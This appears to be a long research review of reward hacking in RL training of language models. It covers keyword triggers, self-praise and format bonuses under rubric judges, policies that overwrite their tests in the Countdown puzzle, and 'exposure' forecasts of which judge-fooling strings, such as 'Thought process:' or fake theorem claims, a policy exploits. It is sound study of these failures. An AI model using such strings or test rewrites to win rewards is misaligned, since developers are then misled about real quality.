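To explain why "python" and "Certainly" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger tend to be right. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger

The true advantage is the one an answer would have under a correct checker. Suppose two of the four answers to every problem are right. Each right answer then has a true advantage of about 0.87, and each wrong one about −0.87. If 60% of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.6 × 0.87 − 0.4 × 0.87, or about 0.17, and if only 40% are right, it is about −0.17.

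The researchers then trained about 60 OLMo policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The paper describes four of them in detail. The last column of the table shows the product of the two preceding numbers.

| Trigger | True reward after training | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.68 | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| "add the first" | 0.72 | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 |
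| "let me verify" | 0.89 | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 |
| "reason step by" | 0.02 | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 |

Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows this product. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the four examples don't support doing so. As the product falls, the final reward first rises and then drops almost to zero. Ranking the examples by the absolute size of the product doesn't give the right order either.

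It works better to consider how common a phrase is separately from whether it tends to accompany right answers. A phrase that tends to accompany right answers leads to a plateau, even if it is fairly rare at first. One that tends to accompany wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common, but does little harm if it is rare. "Reason step by" was common because the prompt asks the policy to reason step by step. The policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering.

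The harmless phrases are a little puzzling. An answer with "let me verify" always got full reward, which should have made the phrase more common, but it disappeared. Egashira and colleagues point out that the true reward did not reinforce it. Perhaps the policy learned a more direct solution style so quickly that the phrase disappeared before the extra reward could have much effect.

Even the phrases described as rare were also fairly common before training. The researchers only tested phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, so the rarest would have appeared in about 13 of the first 256. Many exploits of natural judges probably start out far less common. Lyu and colleagues tested such a case with a judge they had engineered to accept every answer that lacked the required box. One policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. A policy they had not seeded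 produced only five responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 answers and never exploited the judge.

In another set of runs, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct total, on either side. They then used checkers that accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. The one-sided checkers made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies trained with them ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy toward overestimates or underestimates.

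### Flaws that work only part of the time

The planted keywords worked every time, but most natural flaws are less reliable, so Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rewarded "python" only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, though the Qwen policy began to collapse before starting to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the flaw, and both learned almost as well as with a correct checker.

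Gupta and Joshi say the result at 50% occurred because the conditional advantage was too low. That explanation can't be right under the definition above, because conditional advantage depends on whether the answers are correct, not on how often the flawed checker rewards them.

At the 80% setting, an answer containing "python" earns about 0.8 on average. A Qwen policy that has learned to add correctly can earn about 0.86, so it eventually does better by solving the problems. At 50%, solving the problems becomes the better strategy much sooner. The policy was also closer to solving the problems than its starting accuracy suggests, since it already got 53% right when the researchers made its word choices less random.

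At the start of training, though, the trick would have earned more than an average honest attempt (about 0.5 versus 0.2). The policy presumably learned to add before it had produced enough rewarded code to change its behavior. If so, a flaw that is harmless on problems the policy learns quickly could ruin training on problems it can't solve.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the damage from flaws that cause a plateau, but with "python" they needed it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct solutions.

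### A wrong answer that works on every problem

A keyword or the phrase "Thought process:" can be reused on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this reusability matters by itself. They trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

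At one extreme, the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and at the other it accepted the same wrong answer, such as 13, for all of them. The false-positive rate was identical in both versions because the checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5% after training, and true accuracy was 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16%, and true accuracy was 84%.

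This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. If the checker accepts 13 on only one problem, it penalizes 13 on the other 63, and those updates also make 13 less likely on the problem where it works. If the checker accepts 13 on every problem, every update that involves 13 makes it more likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

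The ten runs averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%. With a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, the shared wrong answer took over far more often. Li, Pandey and Chen had seeded the model with examples of the wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy would find them unaided. But it isolates one reason an empty phrase can spread through a whole run.

Two judge repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policy accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. The errors most worth fixing are the wrong answers that a model already gives to many different questions.

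### A bonus on top of a rubric score

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted flaws in a setting much closer to real use. Their policy was Qwen3-4B, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored its answers against rubrics. The larger model also checked each answer separately for one chosen feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The rubric score goes from 0 to 1, so the feature was worth as much as half of a perfect answer. The researchers used the rubric score on its own to track real quality. The score isn't a fully independent check, because it is also part of the reward and comes from a model with its own biases. But it differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average in a small sample that two of the researchers graded.

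The bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. Testing each feature on both VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench gave eight settings, and the policy exploited the bonus in six. On VerInstruct, for example, it stuffed its answers with the word "empower", and on HealthBench it learned to end them with phrases like "feel free to ask".

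Wang and colleagues placed the onset at the step where the share of all answers containing the feature, inferred from the average bonus, reached one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers containing it reached another. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from roughly 16% to 24% for all answers and from 15% to 30% for top-scoring answers, and chose the step that came up most often.

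| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | not given | never |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | not given | never |

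Self-praise, which other teams had seen with rubric judges in runs without a planted flaw, took the longest to appear and lowered performance the most. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The policy that learned a warm tone scored 43.2, and the one that learned a closing phrase scored 44.4. Much like the policies that learned to say "Certainly", these two gained less than they could have without the bonus but were no worse than before training.

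Knowing the onset also lets researchers test automatic detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that could read the prompts, answers and total rewards from a training run and analyze them with its own programs, but they didn't tell it which feature carried a bonus. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error on the three-part format. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of the policy's reasoning and answers, detected nothing in three of the six runs.

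### Does the odds ratio predict the onset?

Wang and colleagues attribute the different onsets to what they call discoverability, which they measure with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, which gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, their odds are 32/68, or 0.47. The odds ratio is then 0.25/0.47, or 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers than in successful ones.

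In their account, a policy finds a feature sooner if the feature often accompanies good answers, because training on quality then reinforces the feature too. This idea is plausible and resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured.

But six data points can't support much of a conclusion. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect match with the prediction. With six points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction arises by chance about 6% of the time. Without the two self-praise runs, the correlation weakens to −0.4, which is meaningless for four points.

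A better argument for the prediction is that the three exploited features come in the predicted order within each dataset, and the chance of this happening in both by luck is 1 in 36. But self-praise comes last in both, and it may have been rare at the start. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of the starting frequency. Defining onset by fixed thresholds rather than by the rise from the starting level makes this worse, because features that are already common start closer to the threshold.

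The two unexploited settings are missing from the comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced those features and might have found them with more training. High odds ratios in those two settings would count against the theory.

### What a larger bonus changed

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 to test whether their conclusions depend on the bonus size.

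| Bonus | Three-part format (VerInstruct): odds ratio | Onset | Particular words (HealthBench): odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

They conclude that features with a lower odds ratio take longer to discover at every bonus size, but their results contradict this at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, where the format had both the higher odds ratio and the later onset. When they calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps, the format's was higher at all three bonus sizes. The theory may still be right, but this test does not support it.

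A larger bonus made the onset earlier. Part of this could come from how onset was measured. A larger bonus raises the average bonus even if the feature is no more common, so if the thresholds stayed the same, the policy needed fewer answers with the feature to reach them.

Wang and colleagues also studied exploitability, or how fast a policy adopts a feature after finding it. In five of the six exploited settings, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. The three-part format spread much more slowly. The researchers suspected that the policy found it hard to write, so they asked the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the particular words every time, the warm tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

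This is a reasonable explanation, but it rests on one slow run. Another possibility is that the policy was drifting toward three-part answers anyway. In the bonus-size experiment, the format reached a frequency of 20% at step 171 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 169 with a bonus of 1.0, and it took about 140 more steps to reach 30% in both cases. If the bonus was driving the change, more than tripling it should have made some difference. Counting three-part answers in a run without any bonus would settle the question.

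The keyword and bonus experiments also differ in whether a correct answer can earn more by exploiting the flaw, which may matter for natural judges. Under the arithmetic checker, a correct answer already earns the maximum, so the keyword adds nothing once the policy can solve the problems. With an added bonus, even a perfect answer earns more if it includes self-praise. This may be why Wang and colleagues' policy eventually learned a feature associated with bad answers, while the rarer phrases of that kind disappeared from the arithmetic runs. A judge that answers only YES or NO works more like the arithmetic checker, while one with a wide scale can work more like the bonus.

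### Cheating learned from worked examples

How common a trick is at the start depends on the policy's earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Countdown number puzzle. The policy could edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the program that tests the solution. The reward depended on passing the test, so the flaw was that the policy could overwrite the test, not that a judge made a mistake.

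The researchers trained eight ready-made models with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then tried again with the other six, first fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In this experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, 1.2% of the solutions cheated. o4-mini had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and the researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do.

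Fewer than 200 cheating examples changed the outcome for some policies. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat 80% to 90% of the time. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. In another experiment with three small models and a fixed number of examples, raising the share of cheating examples made the cheating start earlier.

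The examples may also have taught a particular way to cheat. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so that anything would pass, which was one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

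Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. The test was just as easy to overwrite, but cheating stayed close to zero throughout the run, and the policy learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

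## Predicting before training which flaw a policy will exploit

The Countdown results of Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a weak reward leads to an exploit only if the policy produces the behavior that the reward mistakenly favors. Lyu and colleagues used this idea to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first, by multiplying how often the policy writes a bad answer by how often the judge accepts it.

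The forecast was nearly always right for policies that the researchers had seeded with bad answers. But their unseeded policies exploited none of the flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the natural collapses.

### Exposure

The forecast depends on a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

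Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it claims that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this claim 61% of the time. The claim's exposure, the number of times per step the judge is expected to accept it, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. In another 1% the policy claims that some unnamed theorems prove it right, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 2.3. The theorem claim would look like the bigger risk in a test of the judge alone. Lyu and colleagues predict that the policy will exploit the algorithm claim first, because that claim earns rewards faster at the start.

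The two acceptance rates are real values from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Wang and colleagues explained onset with an odds ratio that requires the first 60 steps of a training run, but a developer can calculate exposure before training begins.

### Fourteen patterns at three doses

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on seven unmodified judges by controlling the policy's habits. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

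The researchers used 14 patterns. Thirteen were kinds of bad answer that Huang and colleagues had written for their probes, and the last was the empty opening that Zhao and colleagues had seen in their collapsed run. For each pattern, the researchers chose one string, such as "{" or "Thought process:", and recorded how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems. They avoided category averages because a single string's rate can differ from its category's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

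The researchers seeded the policy by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy, rotating the doses so that every string had each dose once. A judge may happen to favor the same formats as the policy, and rotating the doses separates the judge's preferences from the policy's. They then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each of two sets of problems to measure its actual propensity to produce each string.

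The original policy had succeeded in one or two of eight attempts on the hard problems and in five to seven on the easy ones.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them covered each combination of the three versions of the policy, four judges and the two sets of problems. Nine more tested whether the findings carried over to three other judges, using only hard problems. The last three were controls without seeding. The researchers later did ten more runs, after recording their predictions for them.

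### Which pattern the policies exploited first

Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs. The table shows how well three measures predicted the outcome.

| Measure | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The values here come from the 24 runs with the first four judges.

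Exposure's lead in AUROC looks small because most strings rarely fool most judges, so the false-positive rate is enough to rule them out. The false-positive rate is much less useful for predicting which of the remaining strings a policy will exploit. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Treating judges that were less accurate on ordinary answers as riskier gave an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

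The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The doses also differed by a factor of 13, which made it easier for propensity to matter. And the results don't establish that the two factors multiply in exactly this way. Lyu and colleagues found that the formula would still have ranked all 12 patterns first if the weight on propensity (in logarithms) were anywhere from about half to about one and two-thirds times the weight on the false-positive rate. It is safer to conclude only that both factors matter and that a simple product captures them well enough.

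Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The curve that the researchers fitted to the main runs works out to:

onset ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

At an exposure of 3.33, this gives step 82. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as expected if exploitation takes hold after a fixed number of rewards. In practice, though, that number varied widely, from 234 to 804 rewarded answers.

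No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems in which some pattern reached that level, 12 led to exploitation, while none of the other eight did. These counts overstate the threshold's accuracy because it comes partly from the same runs. On the three additional judges, a threshold based only on the first four judges predicted the outcome correctly in eight of nine runs.

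The effect of the dose itself is less certain. With the first four judges, there were 112 combinations of pattern and run for each dose, and policies exploited 0 of them at 0.3%, 2 at 1.2%, and 7 at 4%. Exploits rose with the dose, as expected, but the planned test gave p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test had little power because all nine exploits involved the same four patterns. Even the most favorable possible result would have given p = 0.017.

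### Why easy problems protected the judges

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere.

In the first ten steps, the judges accepted about 15% of the pattern answers on both hard and easy problems. But the vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. Because fewer other answers were rewarded on hard problems, a rewarded exploit counted about 2.6 times as much there under GRPO's formula for the advantage.

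A pattern also has to earn more than the policy's average answer, or training will make it rarer. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that takes this into account:

score = propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The earlier example, the claim about an advanced algorithm, works 61% of the time. If q is 0.22, its propensity is multiplied by about 0.94. If q is 0.64, the multiplier is about −0.06, so the claim is a slight disadvantage. This score reached an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because it gives low rankings to patterns that look dangerous on easy problems but earn no more reward than honest work.

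Difficulty would probably matter under other algorithms too. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a rewarded exploit on a hard problem would still have about twice the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, which weakens the comparison. The judges' acceptance rates differed by a similar amount within a single collection, but nobody has trained policies on hard and easy problems from the same collection.

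The result fits natural runs such as Tiwari and colleagues', in which the policy could solve almost none of its training problems. But a developer can't simply avoid hard problems, since those are the ones a policy most needs to learn from.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Seeding strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, a large share, so Lyu and colleagues ran six tests with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern, while the false-positive rate alone, or propensity alone, predicted it would exploit the other.

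In the table, each pattern's exposure is in parentheses, and the range after the predicted onset is the 90% window the researchers recorded.

| Judge | Exploited first | Other seeded pattern | Predicted onset | Actual onset | Onset of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Algorithm claim (3.33) | Theorem claim (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Algorithm claim (3.37) | Theorem claim (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
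| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim (3.23) | Fake system notice (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim (3.66) | Fake system notice (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit all six times. The theorem claim shows this most clearly. With the same judge throughout, the policy exploited the algorithm claim instead of the theorem claim when the theorem claim was rare, but exploited the theorem claim instead of the fake system notice when the theorem claim was more common.

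The forecast was not tested on close cases, though. The predicted pattern always had more than twice the exposure of the other, and the researchers did not train on pairs for which the forecast was unstable. The timing results are also less impressive than they first appear. All six onsets fell within the predicted windows, but the windows are wide, and every onset came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

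In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four. Two of these successes are weak evidence, because the rule rejected a pattern that the policy had not exploited first in the original run, and the same policy, with the same judge and seed, exploited the same pattern first again. In the third, the rule rejected the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy instead exploited the one with the next-highest exposure.

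The fourth prediction failed. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt and never spread.

In the two runs where the researchers blocked the policy's preferred exploit, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to repair a judge one string at a time.

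### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts a policy's first exploit, but the policy may later switch to another. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the policy also began to exploit the other pattern, which had replaced the first by step 300. That second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, which would have seemed safe.

Early in training, an exploit competes mostly with honest attempts that fail, so its success depends on how quickly it collects rewards. Once it appears in most of the answers to each problem, an alternative can spread only if the judge accepts the alternative more often. In all six runs with a later exploit (two main runs, one masked run and these three), the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. The policy must also still be producing the alternative by then. In one run, the policy had stopped writing the theorem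 claim, and the weaker algorithm claim stayed in place.

A policy's final outputs may therefore not show how the exploitation began. Zhao and colleagues counted their policy's answers only after training had finished, so the published distribution can't show whether "Thought Process:" was the first answer that worked or replaced another empty answer.

### The two verifiers again, and newer judges

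Exposure also explains why, in the retest of Huang and colleagues' two verifiers, policies exploited the tuned verifier in all three runs but the untuned verifier in only one. Both verifiers trained the same three seeded policies on hard problems, so only their false-positive rates could have caused the difference. The tuned verifier accepted "{" far more often than the untuned one, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of the problems, compared with 37%.

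With the untuned verifier, a pattern's exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where the policy exploited it. The tuned verifier nonetheless graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% compared with 93.3%).

Most of the judges in this literature are old, so Lyu and colleagues also tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. The researchers did not train against this model because the exposure would have stayed below 0.17 even for a heavily seeded policy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of the problems but "{" on 84.7%.

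Newer judges can be much harder to fool with the well-known phrases and still have one very large vulnerability. The prompts for both models left out the question, an omission that had made older models safer too. The test also covered only 14 fixed strings, all public for some time, and a policy in training could try others.

### What happened without seeding

The four unseeded runs used the two judges that the researchers considered most vulnerable, and none led to an exploit. The original policy gave 19 pattern answers in 174,760, or 0.028 per step at 256 answers per step. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation was about 70 times higher.

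A policy needed about 300 rewards to begin exploiting the judge that Lyu and colleagues had engineered to accept unboxed answers. An unseeded policy earning 0.028 rewards per step, from a judge that accepts every pattern, would need about 10,800 steps to collect that many. The fitted curve gives about 11,300 steps. No run in the study was longer than 300 steps.

The estimate assumes a constant rate, but training makes rewarded patterns more common. In the first run in the table above, the algorithm claim appeared in about 2% of answers at the start, and that share must have at least tripled in 60 steps. If a pattern could triple every 60 steps from any starting point, it would go from 0.011% to 6% in about 350 steps instead of 10,000.

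The one unseeded run for which Lyu and colleagues give a count is evidence against tripling every 60 steps. That rate would have produced several hundred answers with the pattern by step 300, but the policy wrote five, slightly fewer than the eight or so implied by its original rate. This makes sense if an update changes a habit in proportion to how often the policy shows it, because a very rare pattern then grows extremely slowly at first. But the 10,000-step figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, and one lucky cluster of rewards could shorten the wait considerably.

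So this small policy should not have discovered any of the 14 patterns in this much training, and it didn't. But the natural collapses did happen, some after far fewer than 10,000 steps. A more lenient judge can't explain the difference, because the estimate already assumes a judge that accepts everything on the list.

### More answers per step

Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' policies. At the small policy's natural rate, about 0.9 answers per step would fit one of the 14 patterns. A verifier that accepted 63% of those would have rewarded 300 by about step 535. This estimate is fairly close to the actual runs, which went wrong after roughly 450, 400 and 200 steps.

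This may well be a coincidence. The number of updates the policy received matters more than the number of answers, because each update averages over its answers, and one rewarded exploit among 8,192 has much less influence than one among 256. Huang and colleagues split each step into smaller batches of 256, but they don't report whether that means 256 problems or 256 answers. If it means answers, each step contained 32 updates, and a run of 450 steps was closer to 14,400 of Lyu and colleagues' steps. If it means problems, each step contained only four updates, and the calculation greatly overstates the effect of the larger batch.

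Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step in every run, so they never tested this part of their formula. The role of batch size in Huang and colleagues' runs therefore remains a conjecture.

In any case, it can't be the general explanation. Zhao and colleagues' policy wrote 512 answers per step for about 234 steps. At the small policy's rate, it would have written about 13 pattern answers in the whole run, but by the end it was writing almost nothing but pattern answers. The runs by Li and colleagues had 16 answers per step and 8,000 in total, so the same rate predicts less than one pattern answer.

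An audit offers less reassurance when a run samples more answers per step. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure is very probably below 0.19 at 256 answers per step, which looks safe. With the same evidence, that upper bound rises to about 6 at 8,192 answers per step.

### Exploits outside the list

Counting 14 known patterns can't reveal an exploit that isn't on the list. Lyu and colleagues' detectors also skip any answer that contains real mathematical work or a filled answer box. When an answer had a box, their judges saw only its contents, so a policy could have written an ordinary solution, put something worthless in the box, and escaped detection.

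Two people who checked 150 logged answers agreed with the detectors on all of them, but they used the same definitions as the detectors. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers of any kind the judges accepted during the unseeded runs, which would be a more useful count.

In at least one natural run, the policy appears to have found a flaw that was not on the list. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs from a project on teaching models when not to answer. Su was not looking for exploits. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with references. After about 400 steps, GPT-4o's scores for the policy suddenly rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions not used in training.

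The policy had not learned the facts. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3%, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's acceptance rate here is so much lower than the 95% in the training curves. GPT-4o graded the same answers five times with almost identical results, so the errors were systematic.

The change was in the presentation. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%.

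To find out whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their substance. GPT-4o then accepted 17.3% of the answers, up from 5.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o favors structured answers, but it may also have corrected some wrong answers while rewriting them. When a stronger model did the rewriting, acceptance rose to 20.0%, which fits either explanation. Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference answer, which would distinguish the two explanations.

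The run still suggests why a list of degenerate strings can be misleading. Chat models often use headings and bullet points, so a policy produces them easily, and training can reinforce them even if each one raises the chance of acceptance only slightly. The same is true of the disclaimers and long lists that policies learned from rubric judges. Exposure might predict such exploits quite well, but nobody has tried, and someone would first have to suspect the right habit.

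The exploit also began at about step 400, and every run by Lyu and colleagues ended before that point. Only one of the 16 runs went wrong, so a developer who had trained just a few policies could easily have missed the problem. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with one of a few lines and saw no further exploits in many runs. That is encouraging, but the new judge also scores the evaluations, so if a policy slowly learned to exploit it, the rising scores would look like real improvement.

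### Other policies and prompts

The most likely explanation for the run by Zhao and colleagues is that their policy wrote the exploit far more often to begin with. If it also needed about 300 rewards, then with a judge that accepted 90% of the empty openings, it would have had to write one in about 0.28% of its roughly 120,000 answers, or one answer in 360. That is still rare, but it is about 25 times the small policy's rate for all 14 patterns together.

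Such a rate is plausible. Lyu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and finish its solutions, then fine-tuned it on complete, correct answers. Zhao and colleagues describe their starting model only as the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, and a model without instruction training may be more likely to stop after its first line. Huang and colleagues also started from a base model.

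The prompt may also have helped. Zhao and colleagues don't report the prompt for the collapsed run, but in another experiment they asked the model to "give your thought process", and similar wording would make "Thought Process:" a natural first line. Similarly, the policies that Egashira and colleagues told to reason step by step learned to repeat that instruction instead of answering.

Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the same puzzles cheated without having seen examples, which is good evidence that models differ in this way. The idea that this difference explains the "Thought Process:" collapse is a conjecture, but it would be unusually easy to test by sampling 4,000 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the original prompt and counting the empty openings. At a rate of 0.28%, there should be about 11.
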